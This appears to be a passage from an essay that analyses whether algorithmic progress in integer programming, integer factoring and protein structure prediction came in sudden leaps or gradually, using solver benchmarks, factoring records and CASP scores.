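Integer programming solvers start by ignoring the whole-number condition. For the carpenter, that gives 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets. The number of cabinets must be either at most 1 or at least 2, so the solver makes a new linear program for each case. Requiring at least 2 cabinets gives 2 tables and 2 cabinets, for £1,800. Allowing at most 1 gives 3⅓ tables and 1 cabinet, for £2,067, so the solver splits that case again. Allowing at most 3 tables gives £1,900, and requiring at least 4 gives £2,000, which is the most the carpenter can earn from a whole-number plan. This method is called branch and bound. The "bound" part lets the solver drop any case whose linear program gives less than a whole-number plan it has already found.

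A cutting plane can make the branching unnecessary. Adding an eighth of the plank limit to a quarter of the day limit gives t + c ≤ 4.5. Since t and c are whole numbers, their sum is too, so the limit tightens to t + c ≤ 4. This new limit removes the plan with 1.5 cabinets without removing any whole-number plan. Solving the linear program again with this limit gives 4 tables and no cabinets.

Ralph Gomory was developing cutting-plane algorithms by 1957. Commercial solvers nevertheless relied on plain branch and bound until the late 1990s.

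### The theoretical backlog of 1998

In late 2007, Bixby collected every CPLEX release that could handle integer programs, from version 1.2 in 1991 to version 11 in 2007, and ran them on a bank of identical machines. The models came from a library of real-world problems that he had drawn from industry and universities over almost twenty years. The slides give the number of test models as 1,852, after the removal of very easy models, near-duplicates and a few whose linear programs were too hard. (The 2012 article gives 1,892.)

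Each version had 30,000 seconds (about 8.3 hours) to solve each model. Bixby compared each version with the next on every model that at least one of the two solved, counted a failure as 30,000 seconds, and took the geometric mean of the ratios of solution times. The product of these gains is 29,530.

That total is less reliable than the individual steps. Each comparison uses a different selection of models, so the 29,530-fold speedup was not measured on one fixed set of problems. On the other hand, the comparisons understate the gains, because they count a model that would have taken the old version a year as if it had taken eight hours.

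Version 3.0, in 1994, was nearly 5.5 times as fast as version 2.1, mainly because the dual simplex method had matured. That is close to a gain from one idea, but the idea was forty years old and the gain was less than tenfold, so it counts as gradual progress.

Version 6.5, in 1998, was more than ten times as fast as version 6.0. Bixby labels this jump "Mined Theoretical Backlog". Researchers had spent some thirty years publishing methods for integer programming, and almost none had reached commercial solvers. In the 1980s, teams modified commercial codes to demonstrate cutting planes on real problems that had seemed intractable, but the companies didn't adopt them. Bixby thinks the solvers of the 1970s were good enough to dominate the field and cause stagnation. They were also closed systems that outsiders found hard to build on.

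The CPLEX developers set out to include as many of the neglected ideas as they could in version 6.5. The generation of solvers that began that year had nine families of cutting planes, including Gomory's, along with better rules for choosing where to branch, a dozen quick methods for finding a first whole-number solution, and many small ways of simplifying a model before and during the search.

A supply-chain model shows the effect of these methods and a further decade of work. The 1997 version of CPLEX examined 489,870 cases and took 3,466 seconds. The 2007 version added 215 cutting planes, examined 12 cases and finished in 0.63 seconds. The times may come from different machines, but a faster machine wouldn't reduce the number of cases.

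The 1998 jump is best classed as a bundled leap, although it is a borderline case. Many ideas arrived together, and Bixby's comparison of versions can't separate their effects. Whether the gain is large enough to count as a leap depends on the trend it is compared with. The speedups from 1991 to 1994 alone multiply to about 17, so CPLEX had been improving by at least 50% a year since 1991, and a tenfold gain would be worth less than six years of that trend. But seven years is a short record, and much of the earlier gain came from better linear programming inside the solver. The integer methods themselves had barely changed since the 1970s, so they had hardly any trend to extrapolate. The tenfold threshold therefore applies, and version 6.5 just clears it. If the CPLEX trend is used instead, the jump counts as gradual progress.

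The ideas had been public for decades, but the jump in performance still surprised specialists. Bixby believes the leading researchers of the time would have denied that an off-the-shelf solver could handle a large share of real problems.

### From 2001 to 2020, and graphics processors

Integer programming solvers kept improving quickly after 2007. Bixby reports that Gurobi, a newer solver that was initially about as fast as CPLEX 11, became 38.6 times as fast between 2009 and 2015. He puts the total speedup from software since 1991 at a factor of over 1.1 million, and estimates that a 2015 solver on a 1991 computer would be about 400 times as fast as a 1991 solver on a 2015 computer. Bixby helped found the companies behind both CPLEX and Gurobi, so an outside comparison is useful.

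Koch, Berthold, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) made one in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They found much slower progress:

| Period | Problem | Software gain | Per year | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2004 | Linear | 3,300× | 66% | Bixby |
| 1991–2007 | Integer | 29,530× | 90% | Bixby |
| 2009–2015 | Integer | 38.6× | 84% | Bixby |
| 2001–2020 | Linear | 9× | 12% | Koch and colleagues |
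| 2001–2020 | Integer | 50× | 23% | Koch and colleagues |

Computers became about 20 times as fast over the period Koch and colleagues studied, so hardware contributed more than software for linear programs and less for integer programs.

The slowdown in linear programming looks real. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard methods had essentially not improved since 2004. For integer programming, the difference from Bixby's figures is harder to interpret. Koch and colleagues warn that their averages considerably understate the progress, because the old solvers could not solve many problems that now take seconds. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Both records show gradual progress after 1998.

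The main development in linear programming since then is the use of graphics processors. Nobody has had much success in splitting the simplex method across many processors, because each step depends on the one before. First-order methods are far easier to split. They keep a plan and a list of prices for the scarce resources. Each step shifts the plan towards whatever is profitable at those prices, then raises the price of anything the plan overuses and lowers the price of anything it leaves over. For the carpenter, a well-designed version settles at 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, with planks at £75 each and days at £50. Each step mostly involves multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers, which graphics processors do extremely well.

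Researchers at Google and elsewhere published PDLP, a solver of this type, in 2021. Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang followed in 2023 with cuPDLP, which runs on graphics processors. They found its performance comparable to Gurobi's on standard benchmark problems. Several commercial solvers have since added similar methods.

First-order methods do best on very large problems that need only moderate accuracy. They approach the optimum quickly but can take very long to reach it exactly, and integer solvers need an exact corner solution to start branching from. Simplex and barrier methods therefore remain the usual choice for smaller problems and for high accuracy. Because cuPDLP and Gurobi ran on different kinds of chip, the comparison reflects differences in hardware as well as software. On average, cuPDLP matches the best existing solver, which is far short of a tenfold gain, so progress so far has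 been gradual, with larger gains on some huge problems.

AI systems have also started to work on integer programs. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* covers a researcher's report that the model proved optimal solutions to three open benchmark problems in 11 to 34 minutes. Such results can easily mislead. For example, Marcin Polkowski advertised popso, a solver he built with AI, as written from scratch and as solving more problems than HiGHS and SCIP, two established open-source solvers. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts rejects the benchmark results because Polkowski had clearly tuned popso on the test problems. A developer of a rival solver also found parts of HiGHS and SCIP in popso's code.

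### The strongly polynomial algorithm of 2026

Khachiyan's bound on the number of steps depends on how many digits it takes to write the problem down, as well as on the number of variables and constraints. If the carpenter's 24 planks became 24.000001, the bound would rise, even though the number of variables and constraints would stay the same. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a bound on the number of arithmetic operations that doesn't depend on the number of digits. Whether one exists for linear programming was the ninth problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of great open problems.

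In February, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proved that short routes to the optimum exist if the steps may cut across the region, but an algorithm must also find those routes. On 24 November, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves the whole problem. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, describes a 58-page paper by an internal AI model, with key results checked in the proof language Lean. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation the work took or how much people guided it.

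The same release settled an old question about the simplex method. In 1957, Warren Hirsch guessed that the shortest path along the edges of a region, from any corner to any other, has at most as many edges as the number of sides minus the number of dimensions (quoted in Ziegler 2012). The carpenter's region has four sides in two dimensions, and its opposite corners are two edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%, so a weaker conjecture survived, that some polynomial always limits the distance. OpenAI's model disproved this weaker conjecture, on which Kalai had run an open online collaboration in 2010 (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

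So no simplex method that only walks from corner to corner can have a polynomial guarantee, however it chooses its edges. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects little practical effect. The smallest example in the proof has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Simplex codes used in practice also shift a problem's constraints slightly as they run, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a simplex method with such shifts can run in polynomial time. The Hirsch result doesn't supply a faster algorithm, so it is not a candidate for a leap in performance.

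The strongly polynomial algorithm is a candidate, but for now it counts as a theory-only leap. No reports of practical gains had appeared by early December 2026, though eleven days is hardly enough time to write and tune a competitive solver. Any gains may also be small, because commercial solvers mostly work with numbers of about sixteen digits and so seldom need a guarantee that holds for any number of digits. The classification could still change, since Karmarkar's bound took seven years to produce a leading solver.

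## Integer factoring

Factoring a whole number means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it, such as 3 and 5 for 15. A computer can multiply two large primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. The RSA encryption system, introduced in 1977, relies on this difficulty. Anyone who could factor the number in an RSA public key could read the messages encrypted with it.

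Factoring has a simpler yardstick than SAT solving or linear programming, namely the size of the largest number anyone has factored. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes. The prizes ended in 2007, but people still attack the remaining numbers, which help to gauge the security of real keys, as *New RSA number factored* explains. (The names are confusing. RSA-250 has 250 decimal digits, while RSA-896 has 896 binary digits, or bits, which is 270 decimal digits.)

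Factoring records are easy to verify, because anyone can check a factorisation with one multiplication. Their weakness as a measure of algorithmic progress is that they have no time limit, so a team can set a record with a better method, faster computers, or more computers.

### Looking for two squares

The methods that have set the records for factoring general numbers since the 1970s share one idea, which *Integer factorization and discrete logarithm problems* (Gaudry, 2014) calls combining congruences. To factor N, they look for two squares, x² and y², whose difference is a multiple of N. Since x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), each prime factor of N must divide x − y or x + y. If some divide only x − y and the rest divide only x + y, the greatest common divisor of N and x − y, which computers can find very quickly, is a factor of N other than 1 and N.

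Take N = 1,649. The squares just above it leave these differences:

- 41² − 1,649 = 32 = 2⁵
- 42² − 1,649 = 115 = 5 × 23
- 43² − 1,649 = 200 = 2³ × 5²

Dividing 41² and 43² by 1,649 leaves remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1,649. Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 114, and 114 − 80 = 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, so 1,649 = 17 × 97.

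The 115 was no use because no other number on the list is divisible by 23. For a large N, a program collects many differences that have only small prime factors, then finds a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times. Smaller differences are more likely to have only small prime factors, so a better method either produces smaller differences or finds the useful ones faster.

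Michael Morrison and John Brillhart used the continued fraction method in 1970 to factor a 39-digit number. The method squares the numerators of fractions very close to the square root of N, the number to be factored. The differences between these squares and the nearest multiples of N have only about half as many digits as N. But the program has to test each one by dividing it by one small prime after another, and nearly all the differences fail to factor completely into small primes.

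Carl Pomerance's 1981 quadratic sieve uses consecutive squares, as in the example. The differences are slightly larger but follow a pattern. Since 5 divides the difference for 42, it also divides those for 47, 52 and every fifth number after that. The program can mark every difference divisible by 5 in one quick pass, do the same for the other small primes, and spend hardly any time on differences that fail.

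John Pollard proposed the number field sieve in 1988 for numbers of a special form, and other mathematicians extended it to all numbers over the next few years. It does part of the work in an enlarged number system that includes a root of some chosen equation, much as the complex numbers include a root of x² = −1. Each candidate now gives two numbers, and both must have only small prime factors. But for large N, these numbers are so much smaller than the quadratic sieve's differences that the search succeeds sooner.

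### A better growth rate that began with no gain

Mathematicians compare these methods with a standard formula for the number of steps:

L[a, c] = exp(c × (ln N)ᵃ × (ln ln N)¹⁻ᵃ)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a is 1, the formula reduces to Nᶜ, which grows exponentially with the number of digits. If a is 0, it reduces to (ln N)ᶜ, which is polynomial. The continued fraction method takes about L[1/2, 1.41] steps, the quadratic sieve L[1/2, 1] and the number field sieve L[1/3, 1.92]. These estimates depend on unproved assumptions. *A New Provable Factoring Algorithm* (2014) notes that people use such methods to factor large numbers in practice because the methods with full proofs are slower.

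The 1.41 is the square root of 2, so the quadratic sieve can factor a number with roughly twice as many digits in the same number of steps. The number field sieve has a smaller a, which matters most for large numbers, but a larger c.

For a 100-digit number, ln N is about 230 and ln ln N about 5.44. The exponent is then √(230 × 5.44), or 35.4, for the quadratic sieve, and 1.92 × 230^(1/3) × 5.44^(2/3), or 36.5, for the number field sieve. The difference of 1.1 means that the number field sieve needs about e^1.1, or 3, times as many steps. The same calculation for other sizes, ignoring lower-order terms, gives:

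| Digits | Exponent, quadratic sieve | Exponent, number field sieve | Steps the number field sieve needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.4 | 36.5 | 3 times as many |
| 130 | 41.3 | 41.1 | about the same |
| 175 | 49.2 | 46.9 | 10 times fewer |
| 250 | 60.5 | 54.9 | 270 times fewer |
| 617 (a 2,048-bit key) | 101.5 | 81.0 | 800 million times fewer |

In 1990 the record for general numbers was 116 digits, so by this formula the new method offered no gain at the sizes people could reach. Its advantage grew with the size of the number and reached tenfold at about 175 digits. Nobody factored a general number of that size until 2003.

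Lower-order terms matter, so the true crossing point could be somewhat different. Pomerance estimated that the number field sieve factored RSA-130 in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken, a nearly sevenfold gain at a size where the formula predicts almost none. That gain is still less than tenfold, and it came eight years after Pollard's proposal.

The number field sieve therefore counts as gradual progress, even though it was one idea and its advantage eventually became enormous. On numbers of special form, however, it might well pass all three tests for a single-insight leap. In 1990 a team including Pollard used it to factor 2⁵¹² + 1, which has 155 digits and was far beyond the quadratic sieve. Numbers of this kind, which don't include RSA keys, have stayed much easier to factor. Wikipedia's *Integer factorization records* lists 6³⁵³ − 1, a 275-digit number that a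 team began factoring in 2005, while the record for general numbers is still only 270 digits.

### From 20 digits to 250

Grace found that the factoring record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or about 5.5 digits a year. The switch from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve hardly shows in this series. About 600 volunteers used the quadratic sieve to factor RSA-129 between September 1993 and April 1994, sharing the work over the internet. In 1996 another team used the number field sieve to factor RSA-130, which raised the record by one digit.

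Steady growth in the number of digits requires a steep rise in computation. At around 222 digits, the formula gives about 11% more steps for each extra digit, so 5.5 extra digits add about 75%. Grace found that the computing time per record, roughly adjusted for processor speed, had increased about ten-thousandfold since 1990. She could not tell how much of this came from better hardware and how much from using more hardware, and she found no good way to isolate the contribution of better algorithms.

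The quadratic sieve is hard to classify. Factoring records rose from about 50 digits in 1980 to 116 in 1990, which fits the formula's prediction that the sieve could handle numbers twice as long. But the rise took most of a decade and was partly due to faster computers and refinements to the sieve. It is best treated as gradual progress, though comparing the sieve with the continued fraction method on an early-1980s computer might show a leap.

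Progress slowed after 2009, when the record was 232 digits. Researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit (829-bit) number, in February 2020. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the computation took about 2,700 core-years, or 2,700 years of work for one processor core. It ran on tens of thousands of machines over a few months, using the number field sieve and open-source software.

### Two records in 16 days

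The record then stood for six and a half years. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) writes that he factored the number with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that AI coding agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to graphics processors for both factorizations, and that Lu and Weis ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle. The timing alone might suggest a breakthrough, and the first reports did not rule one out. Lu joked about using "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had seemingly not used AI.

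The amount of computation also suggests that the result came from engineering and hardware. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. By the L formula, RSA-896 should take nearly seven times as much as RSA-250, or about 18,000 core-years with the software and processors of 2020. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis needed ten days and about 30 GPU-years. This is equivalent to running about 1,100 graphics processors for ten days, each doing the work of about 600 of the older cores.

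A ratio this large doesn't require a new mathematical idea. A data-centre graphics processor has thousands of small cores, which speed up old methods too. *cuda-mpqs*, a version of the quadratic sieve for graphics processors, factors RSA-100 in 51 seconds on one such chip, compared with a few days in 1991.

The new records are also not far above the trend. At Grace's rate of 5.5 digits a year, the 20 digits gained since 2020 would have taken less than four years, so progress was slower than that rate. Compared with the slower pace of 2009 to 2020, about 1.8 digits a year, the two records together are about five years ahead. That is half of what a leap requires, so they count as gradual progress.

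Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break old 1,024-bit RSA keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to factor such keys and to forge signatures made with them. This could be a leap if the savings were at least tenfold. The 2,048-bit keys in common use remain secure. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring RSA-896, and the L formula gives the same figure.

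### New proofs and a rumour

AI systems have also improved the proven bounds on factoring time. Until October 2026, the best proven bound for a deterministic method, one that makes no random choices, was about N^(1/5) steps, or 10⁵⁰ for a 250-digit number. *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾* (Rousseau, 2026) proved a bound that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N. Claude produced the ideas and the proof, building on a counting method from other AI proofs that had appeared less than a day earlier. The proof language Lean checked every step.

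In November, a Google system called Cogentic proved that a randomized method can factor any number at the number field sieve's growth rate, without unproved assumptions. The best proven bound for randomized methods had not improved since 1992. But the new method's c is 105, against 1.92 for the number field sieve, so it brings no practical speedup, according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) cites a calculation that the method becomes competitive at around 60 trillion bits, which is where it overtakes the 1992 bound of L[1/2, 1]. By the formula, it never overtakes the number field sieve, which has the same a and a much smaller c.

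Both results are leaps only in theory, like Khachiyan's ellipsoid method in linear programming. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) suggests that Google's papers may also have fed a rumour that AI had found a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he trusted what he had heard, but he had not seen the work. He later wrote that the breakthrough he knew about posed no imminent danger to any system in use, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026).

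In late November, 21 cryptographers launched a group to review any such break (Torpey, 2026, *Top Cryptographers Form Emergency Group in Case AI Breaks the Internet*). The group's first statement concerned Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography, which relies on different mathematics from factoring. A practical polynomial-time method would be the clearest single-insight leap in the history of factoring, but by early December nobody had published one.

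### Shor's algorithm

In 1994, Peter Shor found a polynomial-time factoring method for quantum computers. It also uses two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number being factored. For example, when the powers of 2 are divided by 15, the remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, repeating in a cycle of length 4. So 2⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15, and because 2⁴ is a square, 2⁴ − 1 splits into (2² − 1)(2² + 1), or 3 × 5. If the cycle length is odd, or the split gives nothing useful, the method tries the powers of another number.

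For a large N, the cycle can be nearly as long as N, so an ordinary computer would take far too long to find where it repeats. A quantum computer can work on a combination of many powers at once. Shor showed how to make the parts of this combination cancel or reinforce one another so that a measurement reveals the length of the cycle.

Shor's algorithm improves the growth rate far more than any of the sieves did, but it needs hardware that nobody has built. *New RSA number factored* remarks that quantum computers still cannot factor 21 "without cheating". Estimates of the machine needed for a 2,048-bit key have fallen from 20 million error-prone qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) in 2019 to under a million in 2025, though the smaller machine would take days rather than hours. After 32 years, the leap is still only theoretical. It could bring a very large practical gain once the machines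 exist, and how suddenly the gain arrives will depend on how quickly the machines grow.

### Discrete logarithms in 2013

Algorithms for the discrete logarithm problem, which is closely related to factoring, did improve suddenly in practice. *The Discrete Logarithm Problem in Finite Fields of Small Characteristic* (Zumbrägel, 2014) introduces the problem with the powers of 2, which leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11 and so on when divided by 13. Since 11 comes seventh, its discrete logarithm is 7. In a large system the powers come in such an irregular order that finding the exponent is very hard, and several encryption schemes depend on this difficulty.

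Some of these schemes used finite fields of small characteristic, which are number systems where adding together a few 1s, perhaps only two, gives 0. Their elements behave like polynomials, which are much easier to factor than whole numbers.

Progress on this version of the problem was essentially static for nearly thirty years (Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel, 2016, *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic*). The best methods had a = 1/3, like the number field sieve. In February 2013, Joux reduced a to 1/4 (*A new index calculus algorithm*). By June, Joux and three colleagues had a quasi-polynomial method, whose running time grows more slowly than the L formula with any a above 0. Granger and colleagues found another in 2014.

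Programs improved just as abruptly. In 2012 a Japanese team set a record of 923 bits for such fields, using about 900,000 core-hours. In May 2013 Joux solved a 6,168-bit field in under 550 core-hours. Records had grown from 607 bits in 2002 to 923 in 2012, so Joux's was about 170 years ahead of a linear trend, or 45 years ahead of an exponential one. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because the record-setters chose fields whose structure suited the new methods, but the gain is still far above the threshold.

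These advances are best classed as a bundled leap. Joux's first paper alone had two new ideas, one for finding relations between simple elements and another for expressing any other element in terms of them. A separate group reached similar results at about the same time, and the quasi-polynomial methods added further ideas. Some of the ideas also improved the bounds more than they helped in practice. For a later record, Granger and others dropped a type of calculation that was crucial to the a = 1/4 methods, because it was too slow.

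The early quasi-polynomial methods still depended partly on unproved assumptions. *A provably quasi-polynomial algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem in finite fields* (Lido, 2022) removed the need for these assumptions, and Cogentic improved the proven bound slightly in 2026. These results made little practical difference because, as 杨 notes, cryptographers had already stopped using these fields after 2014. The leap did not spread to factoring because whole numbers lack the polynomial structure that the new methods use. The number field sieve is still the fastest published method for factoring large general numbers on ordinary computers.

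## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, so knowing the shape helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs. Biologists can cheaply read the sequence of amino acids from genes, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. Protein structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence.

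Researchers measure progress in protein structure prediction by accuracy, because the programs mostly gave wrong answers no matter how long they ran. SAT solvers and factoring programs, by contrast, improved by reaching correct answers faster.

### CASP and its score

*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reports that several new methods seemed to work well in the early 1990s, but that some researchers may have already known the shapes they were predicting. In 1994 the biologist John Moult and others therefore started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, so nobody can tune a program on the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental shapes, without knowing which team made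 each prediction.

CASP's main score, GDT (global distance test), runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted shape over the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages.

According to Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 contest, a prediction that scores about 20 is mostly random. At about 50 the overall fold is right, and at about 70 the local arrangement is accurate too. They consider predictions that score above about 95 as accurate as models built from experimental data. DeepMind (2020), the AI company behind the Go program AlphaGo, reports that Moult informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiments.

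The four cutoffs make the score roughly logarithmic in the error. If every amino acid were 8 ångströms out of place, the score would be 25, and each halving of the error would add 25 points, up to 100 at 1 ångström. It is therefore reasonable to extrapolate the trend in scores as a straight line, except near the top of the scale.

### Amino acids that change together

Many proteins have relatives whose shapes are known. A program can use such a relative as a template, because related proteins keep much the same shape even when their sequences differ greatly. The hardest targets in CASP have no usable template. Predictions for these targets were essentially random in 1994, and the best still scored below 20 in 1996.

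Over all targets, the best median score rose from 47 in 1994 to around 60 in 2002 and then stagnated, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. Most of the early progress came from better ways of finding distantly related proteins. Simulating the physics of folding worked for some small proteins but not for large ones.

Our World in Data's *Protein folding prediction accuracy* tracks the best team's median score on the hardest targets. From 2006 to 2016, that score moved between roughly 30 and 40, with no upward trend. It then reached about 59 in 2018 and 87 in 2020.

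The idea that ended the standstill dates from the 1990s. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, one positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, the two repel each other, and the protein may fall apart unless the other becomes positive. Among thousands of related proteins from different species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which is called co-evolution. A program can use such pairs to infer which parts of the chain touch, and even a few dozen contacts rule out most possible shapes.

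Amino acids that touch in a protein tend to change together as it evolves, but for a long time, predicting contacts from this pattern worked badly. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C also tend to change together, although they may be far apart. From around 2010, researchers got much better results by fitting all the pairs at once, which helps to separate direct links from indirect ones. But these methods needed many related sequences.

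Neural networks then learned to find contacts in the same data. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports how accurately the best program in each contest predicted contacts between distant parts of the chain. Of that program's most confident predictions, 26.7% were right in 2014 and 74.4% were right in 2018.

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold, which used a neural network to estimate the probability of each possible distance between every pair of amino acids. It turned these estimates into a score for any candidate shape, then adjusted the shape until the score stopped improving. AlphaFold won by an unusually large margin, but it gave the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. Lupas and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational". Other leading teams used similar networks. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019)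 placed third among 98 teams and give these networks much of the credit in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*.

### How far ahead of the trend

AlphaFold 2, a completely new program, entered in 2020. Its median score was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

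AlphaFold 2's predictions were so good that one assessor wondered whether its team had cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check, because they had failed for almost a decade to determine the structure of one protein from their own X-ray data, and a good enough prediction would let them finish. AlphaFold 2's prediction readily let them solve the structure. The next best prediction, which scored about 55, had the right overall fold but too many local errors to do the same.

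How many years ahead each AlphaFold was depends heavily on the baseline. The table uses scores on the hardest targets of about 20 in 1996, 30 in 2014, 40 in 2016 and 59 in 2018, and updates the trend before each new result.

| Entry | Points per year since 1996 | Years ahead | Points per year since 2014 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2018) | 1.0 | 17 | 5.0 | 2 |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 1.8 | 14 | 7.3 | 2 |

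These figures are rough, partly because the 1996 score is for the best predictions from any team. If the baseline were 2006 to 2016, when scores didn't rise, the formula would divide by zero. Together, the two AlphaFolds were about 43 years ahead of the trend from 1996 to 2016.

After the 2018 contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote that average scores might reach about 85 in four years if progress continued at its new pace, though he saw no real reason to expect that without new conceptual breakthroughs. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in two years. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi compared the result to having 2020's image-recognition accuracy in 2012.

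The longer baseline is better because two or three contests are too few to establish a trend. Measured against it, both results were large enough to count as leaps, but the 2018 result continued earlier progress. Scores on the hardest targets had risen by about 10 points between 2014 and 2016, and contact predictions had been improving for four years. The 2018 result is therefore best classed as gradual progress, though it is a borderline case. Someone looking only at the gain from 2016 to 2018 could call it a leap, and could even credit it to one idea, the use of neural networks to analyze co-evolution.

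AlphaFold 2 was a more abrupt change. In the 2020 contact prediction category, the best program was right 75.1% of the time, hardly better than in 2018, although it did better when there were few related sequences. Better contact prediction therefore can't explain AlphaFold 2's gain of 28 points.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts with the target's sequence, a set of related sequences and, where available, a few templates. It keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each amino acid in the target. The other stores what the network has inferred about the relative positions of every pair of amino acids.

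The first main part of the network, the Evoformer, updates both tables in 48 successive blocks. It relies largely on attention, a technique from language processing in which a network learns which pieces of information to combine. Each table affects the other, so an early estimate of which amino acids touch can change how the network processes the related sequences.

The Evoformer updates the pair table in triangles, considering three amino acids at a time. This helps the network keep its predictions consistent with each other. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. A table that breaks this rule can't describe a real shape.

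The second part, the structure module, converts the tables into a 3D shape. It treats the amino acids as separate pieces that all start at the same point, then moves and rotates them into place. At first it largely ignores the bonds that hold the chain together, so it can correct every part of the shape at once. It uses a form of attention called invariant point attention, whose results don't depend on the protein's orientation. The whole network then repeats the process with its own output as a new input, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling.

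The first AlphaFold's network learned only to predict distances, and a separate procedure built the protein's shape from them. AlphaFold 2 was trained end to end, meaning that training adjusted every part of the network to reduce errors in the final shape. An early version of AlphaFold 2 also predicted the shapes of about 350,000 proteins, and the final version learned from the most confident of those predictions as well as from shapes determined by experiment.

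### Does one part explain the gain?

Jumper and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaFold 2 by removing them one at a time, retraining the network and measuring how much accuracy it lost. They found that "a variety of different mechanisms contribute". AlphaFold 2 scored 28 points more than its predecessor on the hardest targets, so removing a part that explained most of the gain should lower the score by more than 14 points. No single removal in their chart lowered it that much. For example, the network has two kinds of triangle update, and either kind alone was enough for highly accurate predictions, though using both worked better.

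Tests that remove one part at a time can underrate a part if another can do the same job. In a separate experiment, removing one sequence database lowered the score by 0.4 points and removing another lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Removing invariant point attention and recycling together also reduced performance far more than removing either alone. The tests also can't show what would have happened if someone had added one of these parts to a program from 2018.

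End-to-end learning is perhaps the best candidate for a single decisive idea. AlQuraishi proposed it after the 2018 contest, and Lupas and colleagues consider it an important part of AlphaFold 2's success. But a few earlier programs also predicted positions directly, and Jumper and colleagues note that these were less accurate than traditional methods. One of them, AlQuraishi's own, didn't use co-evolution. End-to-end learning seems to have needed the Evoformer, or something like it, to work well.

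AlphaFold 2 is therefore a bundled leap. Treating deep learning as a whole as the single idea would not make it a single-insight leap, because deep learning's gains took at least four years to arrive, which is too slow.

### Data, computing power and the team

AlphaFold 2 needed the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein shapes that experimentalists had built over decades. The collection held about 140,000 shapes in 2018, according to Carlos Outeiral's *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. AlphaFold 2 also needed billions of protein sequences, which cheap gene sequencing had made available. Both datasets grew steadily and were open to everyone, so they explain why the leap was possible around 2020 better than they explain why one team made it.

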